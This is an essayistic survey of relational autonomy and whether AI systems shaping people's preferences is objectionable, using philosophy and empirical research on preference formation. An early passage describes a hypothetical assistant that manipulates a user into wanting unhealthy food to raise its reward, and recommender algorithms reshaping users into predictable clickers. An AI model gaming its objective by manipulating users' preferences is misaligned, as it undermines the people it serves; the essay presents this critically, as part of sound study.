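# Relational autonomy and the social formation of preferences

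## Why is it a problem that other people shape what we want?

Relational autonomy is a family of philosophical theories that explain how people can govern their own lives even though others have shaped them and still influence them. Feminist philosophers developed these theories, mostly since the 1980s, in response to an older view that an autonomous person needs nobody. On the relational view, a person gets her language, tastes and many of her ambitions from others but can still run her own life.

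The same view raises a problem for the plausible rule that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences and must not shape them. If nobody's preferences are free of other people's influence, it is hard to say what the rule protects, or why influence from an AI system should count as worse than influence from a parent, a church or a television channel.

### Two ways to satisfy a person

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging healthy habits. So it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. In the end Alice is truly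 satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her first request.

Alice is invented, so her story is not evidence of how often real assistants behave this way, but it illustrates a feature of satisfaction as a target. Satisfaction is a match between what a person wants and what she gets. A system can improve the match by changing what she gets, with better recipes or a well-timed reminder, or by changing what she wants to something easy to supply. Both raise a score that measures only the match, and when her wants are easier to change than her circumstances, changing her wants raises the score more.

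The worry predates today's chatbots. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) illustrated it with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies typically design these to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argued that such an algorithm does better by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict than by simply showing them things they like. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that the algorithms were trying to turn people into "predictable clickers". He also blamed them for the resurgence of fascism, which goes far beyond the mechanism he described. Maximising click-through can reward an algorithm for changing its users, but only measurement can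 show whether any working algorithm has learned to do this and how much it has changed anyone.

Russell's own remedy was to change the machine's objective. He restated it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* as three principles: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. This machine has no fixed goal, such as clicks, to pursue at its users' expense. But Russell knew that the first principle leaves Alice's problem open. An intelligent machine might deliberately modify human preferences, he wrote, "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". His later restatement lists preventing this incentive among the open research problems.

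The machine could instead be told to satisfy the preferences a person has at the start, so that Alice's assistant would gain nothing by talking her out of her diet. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a second invented user, Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot designed to satisfy his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them later. They compare eight such objectives in a formal model and find problems with all of them. Russell (2022) raises the same difficulty in *If We Succeed* by asking whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time. The instruction to satisfy preferences doesn't settle this, so someone has to decide which of a person's successive preferences should count, and on what grounds.

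A ban on shaping preferences is therefore a further value, which its defenders have to justify separately from preference satisfaction. An earlier version is the economist John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, which, as Russell reads it, seems to entitle everyone to whatever preferences they have and to forbid anyone else to change them. Russell thought that no machine could follow such a rule strictly, because every experience changes preferences a little, and a useful household robot changes its owner's experiences just by being there. So a workable ban must distinguish objectionable changes from acceptable ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract for a workshop on AI and moral philosophy, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor block legitimate ones. A value change is legitimate in this sense if it comes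 about by an acceptable process, whether or not the new values are better than the old.

Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, has only partly accounted for this. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), current methods treat preferences as static and as "asocial", meaning independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also criticises treating preferences as static, and extends the criticism to personalised assistants, which aim to satisfy the preferences currently inferred for a user. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that alignment should mean governing how AI systems affect the way people's preferences develop. That proposal needs a standard for distinguishing good development from bad, and the search for one leads back to the philosophy of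 autonomy.

### Preference, autonomy, influence and manipulation

A preference is a disposition to want one thing over another, or to rank it higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes the core notion as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and compares one item with another. Debates about AI often use the word more broadly to include desires and values. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested that his colleagues define preferences through choices alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not follow him, and Alice's case shows why the mental notion is worth keeping. An assistant could change what she orders by hiding the fast-food menu, or change what she wants by dissolving her concern for her health. If preferences were just choices, those two interventions would be hard to tell apart.

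Russell also distinguishes changing a preference from updating it. He has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, and he does not know how he would react. Trying it would teach him something about his own tastes, which he counts as an update. He reserves "preference change" for changes that do not come from evidence about what one's preferences already were, and his extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery. A ban on shaping preferences would presumably target change and still allow updating. The distinction works only to the extent that people already have a settled preference to discover, and the research that Kanwal and Tran survey suggests that people often form their preferences on the spot, from the way someone frames the options.

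Personal autonomy means governing one's life by motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Philosophers distinguish it from moral autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* defines as the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Personal autonomy is the kind at stake when a machine alters someone's tastes or plans. It is hard to say what makes a value "one's own", because almost anything a person values came from some source outside her.

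Influence is the broadest term, covering any effect that a person, an institution or a machine has on what someone believes, wants or does. Manipulation is narrower, and philosophers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the running example of Irving, who wants Tonya to drop her plan and has already tried giving her reasons. He might now make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his own plan, or make her doubt her judgement so that she relies on his. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. Some accounts describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which fits an interface that exploits a bias its users cannot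 see, but fits nagging badly because the target can hardly fail to notice it.

A ban on shaping preferences would forbid much more than a ban on manipulation. Someone who takes a friend to her first opera may change the friend's tastes for life, openly and without tricks or pressure. Most people would call that a gift. Anyone who wants to forbid an AI system from having the same effect needs a reason other than manipulation.

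### Where relational autonomy came from

Feminists attacked older ideals of autonomy, including those of Immanuel Kant and John Rawls. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law regardless of the desires a person happens to have. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their social position, their talents or their idea of a good life. Feminist critics, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* surveys, called the self in such theories "atomistic" because philosophers had abstracted it from the social relations in which actual people live. The critics also disliked the accompanying ideal of the self-made man, since they doubted that self-sufficiency was a good goal. If autonomy requires independence from others, women who value their relationships don't count as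 autonomous and miss out on the social and political advantages of that status.

A related complaint concerns *homo economicus*, the rational chooser of economics, who ranks his desires and then satisfies as many as he can. In this picture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on the Self* (1999), "no one seems to be born and raised". It doesn't matter how a desire was formed, as long as it wasn't through coercion or fraud. Feminists replied that women often absorb norms that hold them back, until those norms govern what they want. A woman who has absorbed such norms ends up worse off when she satisfies her desires more completely. These critics were writing about markets and marriages, but Alice's assistant exploits the same failure to consider where desires come from. The assistant creates a convenient desire and then satisfies it, while homo economicus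 unquestioningly satisfies one that already suited somebody else before he acquired it.

Most of the philosophers who kept working on autonomy rebuilt the concept rather than rejecting it as a masculine fantasy, partly because they couldn't explain what oppression does to a person's choices without saying what choosing freely would be. The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky argued in 1989 that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships—with parents, teachers, friends, loved ones" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Annette Baier had made a similar point in 1985 by calling human beings "second persons", heirs to the people who formed and cared for them.

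Mackenzie and Stoljar (2000), in *Relational Autonomy*, gathered this work into a collection of essays that rejects the charge that autonomy is inherently masculinist. They describe the theories as sharing a broad premise, that people are socially embedded and that their identities form within relationships and under the combined pressure of race, class, gender and ethnicity. Baumann (2008) observes that most recent theories of autonomy are relational by that standard. The debate has moved from whether autonomy has social conditions to which ones it has. Some theorists focus on a person's capacity to reflect on her desires, others on her self-respect or on the options and power she has. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, describes the common aim as distinguishing the social phenomena that help people's agency from those that hinder it.

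Distinguishing between kinds of influence matters for AI. Relational theorists never held that all influence is equal, but they still have to explain how kinds of influence differ. Sceptics doubt that any such explanation is possible for AI.

### The sceptical argument

The sceptic takes the relational theorists' starting point and turns it against the ban:

1. Other people and social conditions help to form every preference a person has.
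2. So nobody has an unshaped self, a self whose desires owe nothing to other people.
3. A ban on AI systems shaping preferences needs either an unshaped self to protect or a morally relevant difference between AI influence and the influence of family, culture and media.
4. There is no such difference.
5. So the ban is arbitrary.

A similar argument appears in the dispute over nudges, which are small, deliberate changes to how a choice is presented. A surgeon has to state the odds of an operation as either a survival rate or a death rate, and patients respond differently to the two. Some defenders of nudging, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conclude that because some framing is unavoidable, choosing it on purpose is not manipulative, but others reject that inference.

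The opening premise is empirical, and the evidence for it comes from psychology, sociology and economics. Russell notes that newborns lack the rich preferences of adults and thinks they probably acquire many of them by absorbing whatever preferences would explain the behaviour of those around them. His earlier book names some exceptions, since biology accounts for the wish to avoid pain, hunger and thirst. These are counterexamples to the word "every" in the premise, though such basic preferences are hardly the reason for a ban on AI influence. The more useful evidence concerns how much social influence, temperament and a person's own decisions each contribute to the preferences people care about.

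Showing that there is no unshaped self requires a conceptual argument as well as data about where preferences come from. The conclusion follows easily if a self is just a bundle of preferences, but if a self is partly a capacity to examine preferences and discard some of them, knowing their origins leaves much of the question open. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a "true" self for autonomy to express. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some who think society constitutes the self deny that autonomy exists.

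Under the third premise, a defender of the ban has two options, but there may be others. A ban might protect a person as she is now, with her current preferences, however she acquired them. Or it might protect her part in deciding what she becomes. Experiments cannot show whether either deserves protection, so that question has to be settled by moral argument.

Assessing premise 4 requires both kinds of inquiry. Studies can measure how strongly and how visibly AI systems shape people's preferences compared with parents or newspapers, but measurement can't settle whether a difference matters morally. The premise denies that there is any relevant difference, so a single one would refute it. In the sceptic's favour, familiar influences are often objectionable. Russell points out that it is accepted practice for businesses to mould preferences through advertising and even chemical addiction.

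If all the premises hold, it is inconsistent to treat AI influence more harshly than other influence. We could remove the inconsistency by dropping the ban, or by extending it and objecting to advertisers and propagandists on the same grounds as the machine. When Russell compares a machine that gradually moulds people's preferences with the culture and propaganda that fit them to "existing power structures", he is describing a problem that human societies already have, not excusing the machine.

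## Is any desire, or any self, free of social influence?

The sceptic starts from the premise that other people and social conditions help to form every preference. Readers can easily but mistakenly infer the stronger claim that society determines every preference completely, so that anyone who knew all the social influences on a woman could work out everything she wants. A separate claim is that the content of preferences is social, because nobody could have them without a shared language and shared practices.

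A chess example shows the difference between a desire having social content, being partly caused by other people, and being completely determined by society. Nobody could want to castle early if other people had not invented the game, so the content of that wish is social. A player's father may have taught her chess and praised her for playing safely, which contributed to the wish. But her brother had the same lessons, and he likes to attack at once. If society completely determines every preference, some other social difference between the two children must explain this, such as a daring friend or a different book. Perhaps there was one, but the brother may also have been born bolder.

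### What twins reveal about nature and upbringing

Economists have used twins to estimate how much of the variation in people's preferences comes from genes. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins resemble each other more closely in a trait than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

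The standard model divides the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to one: genes (A), the environment that siblings have in common (C), and everything that is unique to one twin (E). The correlation between identical twins is then A + C, and the correlation between fraternal twins is ½A + C. Subtracting one from the other and doubling the result leaves the genetic share:

A = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

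If willingness to take risks correlated at 0.30 between identical twins and 0.18 between fraternal twins, genes would account for 24% of the variation, the shared home for 6%, and everything else for 70%.

Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, applied this method to Swedish twins who made choices about giving money away and taking risks. Genetic differences explained roughly 20% of the variation in these preferences. Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, pooled the twin studies that had measured attitudes to risk through people's choices. They attributed 25% of the variation to genes, 68% to the unique environment, and almost none to the shared home.

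The 68% attributed to the unique environment covers more than social influence. It includes a persuasive teacher, but also a childhood illness, a lucky bet at fifteen and any measurement error. Error may be a large part of it, since one group of economists estimated that about 40% of the variation in experimentally measured risk preferences is noise. Kettlewell and colleagues tried to remove this noise in a study of 560 pairs of adult Australian twins. They paid the twins real money for their choices and used a statistical model that allows for mistakes. With the noise removed, genes accounted for 36% to 48% of the variation in attitudes to risk, and the shared home for 8% to 15%.

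The results for patience were quite different. In the model Kettlewell and colleagues prefer, genes explained none of the variation in how much people discount delayed rewards, and the shared home environment explained 33%. Without the adjustment for attitudes to risk, the genetic share rose to about 27%. Estimates also vary between methods, so the exact percentages are unreliable. A study that examined the DNA of more than 900,000 people directly put the heritability of self-described willingness to take risks at only 5%, though Kettlewell and colleagues expect such methods to underestimate heritability.

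These percentages describe differences between people in one population, so an estimate of 20% doesn't mean that a fifth of a woman's generosity came from her DNA. An influence that affects everyone equally doesn't add to those differences. If every Swedish school taught children to admire giving, and taught it equally well, the whole country might become more generous while the lessons accounted for 0% of the variation. Twin studies therefore cannot rule out that every preference is partly social, however large the genetic share.

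Twin studies count against the view that society completely determines what people want. Among twins from one country, most of whom grew up together, some of the differences in what they want are associated with differences in their genes. A social determinist might answer that genes work through social treatment. For example, adults let a bold child climb higher, and the climbing makes her bolder still. This is quite likely true, but the adults are still responding to something about the child that they didn't create.

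### Social influence from the womb to the village television

Some tastes in food are a clearer exception to social formation. According to *The Development and Public Health Implications of Food Preferences in Children*, infants innately like sweet, salty and savoury tastes and reject sour and bitter ones. Yet other people start to influence a child's tastes before birth, because flavours from the mother's meals pass into the amniotic fluid that the fetus swallows.

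The best-known experiment was reported in *Prenatal and Postnatal Flavor Learning by Human Infants* (2001), by Julie Mennella and colleagues. They randomly assigned pregnant women to drink either carrot juice or water over three weeks of the last trimester. When the babies were nearly six months old, they tried carrot-flavoured cereal. Those exposed to the flavour in the womb made fewer negative faces while eating it, and their mothers thought they enjoyed it more. They also ate somewhat more of it, but *Considering Nature and Nurture in the Etiology and Prevention of Picky Eating* gives a p-value of 0.34 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

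The experiment was small, with 15 exposed babies and 14 unexposed ones in the relevant comparison. Ustun, Covey and Reissland (2023), in *Chemosensory continuity from prenatal to postnatal life in humans*, calculated a standardised effect on the babies' negative faces of only −0.15, with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with no effect. They found a much larger effect, 1.24 standard deviations, on how long newborns turn their heads towards a familiar flavour's smell, but that figure rests on two studies of about twenty babies each. Reissland, Einbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Do Human Fetuses Form Long‐Lasting Chemosensory Memories?*, followed children whose mothers had swallowed capsules of either kale or carrot powder in the last weeks of pregnancy. At age three, the children still made fewer negative faces at the smell they had met before birth, but only 12 of the original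 34 remained in the study. Together, the studies make it likely that some flavour learning happens before birth, though its strength and duration remain uncertain. If it does happen, a family's cooking starts to shape a child's preferences before she can accept or refuse anything.

The best evidence on preferences with more moral weight comes from a German trial that Fabian Kosse and colleagues reported in *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020). They randomly offered a mentor for a year to roughly 200 of about 600 primary-school children from disadvantaged families in Bonn and Cologne. Each mentor, usually a university student, spent an afternoon a week with the child cooking, playing or visiting places. The researchers measured prosociality by combining how much the children shared in experimental games, how far they trusted others, and how considerately they behaved in everyday life. The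 mentored children scored higher than the control group, and still did two years after the programme ended. The researchers judged the increase large enough to close the gap between these children and better-off ones.

Mentors were assigned at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence of a social cause. One weakness is that the reports of everyday behaviour came from mothers, who knew whether their child had a mentor. This is less of a problem for the games. The result is also an average, so some children with a mentor surely remained stingy, and some without one became generous.

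Adults' attitudes can also change quickly. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) used surveys of rural Indian households from 2001 to 2003, a period when 21 of the 180 villages in the sample got cable television. Interviewers asked women whether a husband may beat his wife, for instance if she leaves the house without telling him, and whether they wanted their next child to be a boy. In the villages that got cable, acceptance of beating and the preference for sons fell compared with the other villages, and women reported more say in household decisions. Some of these changes were about as large as the difference associated with five extra years of education. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, says in its summary, *The Power of TV*, that cable probably changed attitudes by exposing households to other, often more progressive, social norms.

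Cable television did not reach villages at random, so villages that were already changing might have got it sooner. Jensen and Oster checked for earlier trends and found none that would explain the results. A harder problem is that the surveys recorded what women told an interviewer. A woman who has watched city dramas for a year may have changed her mind about wife-beating, or may have learned which answer educated people expect. Births also fell, which suggests that at least some of the change went beyond what women told interviewers.

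The Indian case is also awkward for the view that social influence is a single force acting on an otherwise uninfluenced person. Before cable arrived, families and neighbours had already taught these women to tolerate beating. Television brought a competing social influence, and for some women it may have been the first serious challenge to what they had been taught.

People's choices also shape their preferences. After choosing between two options, people often come to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. The research Kanwal and Tran review suggests this happens mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. A student who struggles to decide between law and medicine, and narrowly chooses law, may be a committed lawyer ten years later partly because she chose it.

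### Which claim survives?

Newborns' tastes and the genetic differences between twins show that society does not completely determine every preference. A few preferences, such as a newborn's liking for sugar, form without social influence, but it is very plausible that society contributes to all of a person's ambitions, loyalties, political views and tastes in music. No experiment could establish this for every such preference. The German and Indian studies show that these kinds of preferences respond to social influence, and it is hard to think of a career or a cause that someone came to care about without hearing of it from anyone.

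The claim about content is stronger than it first appears, though it too has exceptions, such as thirst, which needs no language. But nobody could want to be a judge, get married or win a lottery in a world without courts, weddings or money, and the economists' experiments on risk also depend on money. Even unspoken manners can supply the content of a wish. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on the right distance and mind when a stranger gets it wrong, though they couldn't state the rule. A man who wishes his colleague would step back wants a distance defined by his community's habits.

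But a practice that makes a preference possible usually makes its opposite possible too. Without marriage, nobody could want to marry or make a point of staying single. A shared language gives a young woman the words to consider becoming a nun or a banker, and to explain why she rejects both. So the social content of preferences limits what she can want, but doesn't determine which of the available options she will want.

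Inborn tendencies are also subject to social influence. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, gives the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious. She might grow up to be a pacifist, or she might decide that only a strong state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down, and join the police. Her early tendency is real, but her experiences and the ideas she meets will determine how it develops.

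The sceptic now has enough evidence for the next step, that no adult has an unshaped self. The preferences that society does not explain are also shaped by things nobody chooses, such as genes and childhood illnesses. Even if the twin studies had put society's share at zero, the twins would still have had no control over what made them.

### Can anyone choose her own values from the beginning?

Suppose a woman decides to become more generous because she admires her aunt. That admiration is itself a value, or rests on one. She either chose that value because of an earlier one or did not choose it at all. Since she has not made infinitely many choices in her finite life, the chain of earlier values must end in ones she did not choose. This regress rules out complete self-creation, whatever mixture of genes, upbringing and luck she started with.

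The philosopher Joel Feinberg's *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) considers parents who want their child to determine her own life and therefore try not to decide it for her. They cannot avoid deciding much of it, because the schools, music lessons and dinner conversations help form the adult who will later do the choosing. To determine her own self, the child would already need a self to do the determining, and to have made that self she would need an earlier one still. This is Feinberg's paradox of self-determination.

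Feinberg responded by denying that the self is made at any single moment. A baby has a temperament from the start and responds to her parents in her own way, which affects what they do next. Her contribution to what she becomes is small at two and much larger by ten. At every stage, the self that helps to make the next one is a product of outside influences and of an earlier, less developed self. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg added that someone has to implant the habit of reasonable self-criticism in a child if she is to play much of a part in her own growth. Parents who gave their daughter no values, in order to leave her free, would leave her with no basis for choosing.

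If the baby's first contribution came from outside her, and each later one came from earlier contributions plus more from outside, then all of it ultimately came from outside, however small the steps. Feinberg's answer still works if being self-governing is like being a competent speaker, an ability that someone can acquire from others and then really have. A child learns her whole language from other people, word by word, but by the age of six she is a competent speaker who says things that nobody taught her and nobody has said before.

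In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Robert Noggle traces the regress to the idea that a value is authentically a person's own only if her existing, authentic self produced or accepted it. Applied without exception, that rule makes every value inauthentic, since the first self had no earlier self to approve it. Noggle therefore exempts the first self. A very young child has impulses and attachments, but they are not yet stable or coherent enough to amount to a self, so upbringing at that stage does not override anyone's own values. As a stable core gradually forms, its elements are hers because they make up who she is. From then on, it makes sense to ask whether a new value grew out of her existing concerns or arose in some other way.

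This lets a defender of the ban distinguish early from late shaping without relying on an unshaped self, a distinction the sceptic's premises seemed to exclude. Teaching a toddler to share helps to create the person, whereas implanting a new ambition in a forty-year-old while she sleeps changes an existing person who has views about what she wants to become. But this means authenticity can't explain every complaint about upbringing. If a boy's parents teach him from infancy to hate their neighbours, his first settled self may authentically hate them. The parents have wronged him and the neighbours, but for other reasons, such as the harm they did or the abilities they failed to give him.

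Galen Strawson drew a much bleaker conclusion from the same regress. His Basic Argument, which he set out in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), runs roughly as follows:

1. What a person does, when she acts for reasons, follows from the way she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in the respects that matter.
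3. To be responsible for the way she is, she must have chosen to be that way, and she must have chosen on the basis of principles or preferences for which she was already responsible.
4. That requires a further choice behind those principles, and another behind that one, without end.
5. So nobody is ultimately responsible for what she does.

Strawson accepted that people can change themselves. A man who hates his temper may work on it for years and succeed. But his desire to change and his persistence followed from the way he already was. If a random event in his brain had given him the persistence instead, he would be lucky but no more responsible.

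Feinberg and Noggle can accept nearly all of this, and they agree that the chain ends in something unchosen. They disagree with Strawson about what a person needs for her life to be her own. Applied to autonomy, the second step of his argument would state that nobody governs herself by her own values unless she is ultimately responsible for having them. Feinberg and Noggle reject that requirement, and Strawson's argument gives them little reason to accept it, because he was discussing something far more demanding, the kind of responsibility that would make it just to reward some people in heaven and torment others in hell. One can doubt that anybody deserves eternal torment and still think that a woman who left an arranged engagement to study engineering is running her own life, while her sister, whose brothers lock her in the house, is not.

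Agnes Callard, whose account Ammann discusses, uses "aspiration" for the process of acquiring a value that one's old values do not already contain. For example, someone takes a course in classical music because she dimly senses that there is something in it, and she wants to come to love it before she has a music lover's reasons. Callard's account doesn't stop the regress, since that dim sense also came from somewhere, probably from someone else, such as a friend who loves Schubert. But it does undermine the view that each choice of a value merely works out the consequences of earlier values. The student's starting point leaves open what she will end up caring about, and her own efforts over the next few years help to settle it.

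### Can people step back from the attachments that formed them?

Political philosophers argued about a similar question in the 1980s. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel accused John Rawls of relying on an "unencumbered self", a chooser whose identity doesn't depend on her aims and attachments, so that she could change any of them and still be who she is. Sandel thought Rawls needed such a self to explain why a just state should protect people's freedom to choose their ends and stay neutral about which ends are good.

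Sandel thought that no one can stand back from every attachment. People belong to families, nations and traditions, and some of those loyalties partly define who they are. A devout woman may experience her faith as part of herself rather than as an option she picked from several. When she asks how to live, she is partly trying to understand what her faith already commits her to. In his view, someone who could stand back from every attachment would be "wholly without character, without moral depth", rather than a model of freedom. He also uses the regress argument against liberals here, since such a person would be unable to choose without any basis for choosing.

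Will Kymlicka replied in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) that liberals don't need the self that Sandel attacked, only the claim that no particular end is beyond re-examination. A woman who questions her faith compares her life as a believer with another life she can imagine, relying on her other commitments, such as those to honesty and to her children. Later she may question her commitment to honesty and rely on something else. She must always take some ends for granted while she reasons, but it doesn't follow that there is any one end she must always take for granted.

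Kymlicka has the stronger logical argument. Sandel is right that choosing requires attachments, but this does not show that any given attachment is fixed. Sandel himself allowed that people take part in shaping their identity, so the two are closer than their rhetoric suggests. His criticism is more persuasive as a claim about psychology. Some ends may be open to question in principle even though the person who holds them could not give them up without breaking down, or could not even seriously imagine doing so. For example, calling a seventy-year-old monk's commitments "revisable" may describe very little about his actual life.

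The exchange matters for the sceptical argument because it describes a self that is thoroughly social but still has an ability that somebody could damage, namely the ability to re-examine its ends one at a time. Protecting that ability wouldn't require a person to have formed any of her ends alone.

### Can a socially constituted self resist?

Some participants in the feminist debate doubted that there is a self that could re-examine its desires. In her early work, Judith Butler argued that personal identity, the sense that one has a definite inner character, is an illusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, the self is a shifting meeting point of many discourses, which are roughly a society's ways of talking about and sorting people. Gender in particular is a bodily style that looks natural because people constantly imitate and repeat certain norms. On this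 account, society forms both a girl's preferences and the self that has them.

Seyla Benhabib thought Butler's view threatened feminism. In their exchange in *Feminist Contentions* (1995), she accepted that people are formed within a language, a culture and a set of stories about men and women, but rejected the stronger thesis that the self is nothing more than a position in language. She asked how a woman who is only the sum of her gendered performances could ever stop performing for a while and get a say in writing the play. A movement for women's emancipation needs women who can do this. In Benhabib's view, people are both author and character in their life stories, and they can revise some of the story even though others wrote its beginning.

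Butler answered that Benhabib had confused being constituted by society with being determined by it. In fact, Butler wrote, "the constituted character of the subject is the very precondition of its agency". Norms last only as long as people keep repeating them, and no repetition is exact. A drag performer repeats the gestures of femininity in a way that shows they are performed. Activists took the word "queer", which others had used to shame them, and made it a name to be proud of. Both the performer and the activists used their society's materials against it, without having to get outside it first.

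These examples are convincing as far as they go, and they count strongly against the idea that someone made by society can only do what society wants. But as Benhabib noticed, they don't separate resistance from other kinds of change. A norm can change because somebody defies it, but it can also change because people are careless, as pronunciation does over a century. To tell resistance from carelessness, we have to ask whether the person saw what the norm was doing, objected to it and meant to do otherwise. Benhabib wanted an account of how people develop the inner resources for this, from infancy onwards. Butler's theory explains why there are always openings for change, but it explains less about why one woman uses them and another does not.

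Part of the answer may lie in the number of influences on a person. Feminists who write about intersectionality, the way that race, sex and class combine in one life, point out that somebody who belongs to several groups can see each from the standpoint of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of African-American women, who have been especially aware of racism within feminism and of sexism within the struggle for racial justice. Their awareness did not require a self free of social influence, because they had been shaped by several conflicting influences. The Indian villages fit the same pattern if the women there began to judge their neighbours' norms by what they saw on television. Conflicting influences do not guarantee good judgement, however, and can leave someone confused or easily swayed by whoever spoke to her last.

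### Being formed by society and being unable to judge it

Linda Barclay's essay *Autonomy and the Social Self* (2000), in Mackenzie and Stoljar's collection, distinguishes several claims that critics of autonomy tend to conflate when they call the self social. One is that social forces have caused people to be as they are. Barclay accepts this claim but denies that it threatens autonomy. She argues that an autonomous person is subject to social influences like everyone else, but helps shape her own life by reflecting on what she has received, keeping some of it and changing some, whereas someone without autonomy absorbs it passively.

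The ability to respond in this way is a social product too. Children learn to give reasons because adults ask them for reasons. Adults still need friends who will listen to their ideas and tell them when one is silly. Barclay thinks autonomous people owe others a debt for this, and she sees no conflict between that debt and their autonomy.

She is more critical of the view, which she associates with communitarians such as Sandel, that a person's attachments partly constitute her identity. Feminists can agree if this means only that relationships matter enormously to people. But if it means that people cannot reject the roles and communities they grew up in, it is false of many women, and feminists especially should not accept it. Women have left churches, marriages and whole ways of life, often after absorbing the same lessons as the women who stayed.

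The sceptical argument is worrying only if "society caused her to value this" implies that she can't judge whether it is worth valuing. Barclay's distinction shows that this doesn't follow. Her judgment also has social causes, but that is no objection to it. A mathematician learned arithmetic from her teachers, and she can use it to catch their mistakes. The comparison has a limit, because arithmetic has right answers that anyone can check, whereas the standards by which a woman judges her upbringing may carry its biases. If her community taught her that obedience is the highest virtue, she may examine her life carefully and approve of it because it is obedient. Philosophers who make autonomy depend on reflection have to account for such cases.

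Still, people whose beliefs have similar social causes can differ in their ability to judge those beliefs. Suppose two sisters grew up in the same strict religious household and both remain believers. The older one has read the critics, argued with an uncle who left, and can explain what would change her mind. The younger one learned that doubt is a sin, and whenever a question about God occurs to her, she becomes frightened and prays until it goes away. Social influence has pervaded both lives, and it would be hard to argue that it shaped one sister's faith more than the other's, but only the older sister can currently judge what her family taught her.

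## Can reflection make a socially formed desire one's own?

The older sister's faith seems to be her own because she has examined it. Procedural accounts of autonomy likewise count a desire as autonomous if it passes a test of reflection or history, whatever its content and whoever first taught it. If such a test works, a defender of the ban can accept that society forms people's desires and still distinguish the desires that are a person's own from those that aren't. Philosophers have applied these tests to one invented woman in particular, because she seems to pass them and many readers think she shouldn't.

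### The Deferential Wife

Thomas Hill's *Servility and self-respect* (1973) describes a wife who defers to her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and has sex whenever he is in the mood. When a more attractive job comes up for him in another city, she moves willingly and counts her own friendships and her liking for the old place as insignificant. She tends not to form interests, values or ideals of her own, and when she does, she treats them as less important than his. She is glad and proud to serve him. Hill specifies that she loves her husband and is happy, but that her conduct isn't simply an expression of love or a way to be happy, and that he doesn't defer to her on other matters in return.

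Hill's puzzle was moral. Servility looks like a fault, yet if the wife sacrifices only her own interests, it is hard to see what right anyone has to complain. Later philosophers asked whether she governs her own life. To separate that question from others, Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, stipulates that her husband doesn't threaten her, that a divorce wouldn't ruin her, and that deference isn't just the best of her bad options. A woman who defers grudgingly because she needs a roof over her head is more like someone who hands her purse to a mugger. Her situation is unjust, but she hasn't internalized the injustice. Garnett thinks that many, and probably most, women in unequal relationships are like this woman, so the wife is an artificial case, used to examine what happens when someone sincerely values her own subordination.

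### Desires about desires

The best-known procedural account comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt noticed that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may have a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire to be rid of that craving. People can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In Frankfurt's example, which Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* retells, a psychologist who treats drug addicts would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt cared more about second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to move one to act. He called a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton", because it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

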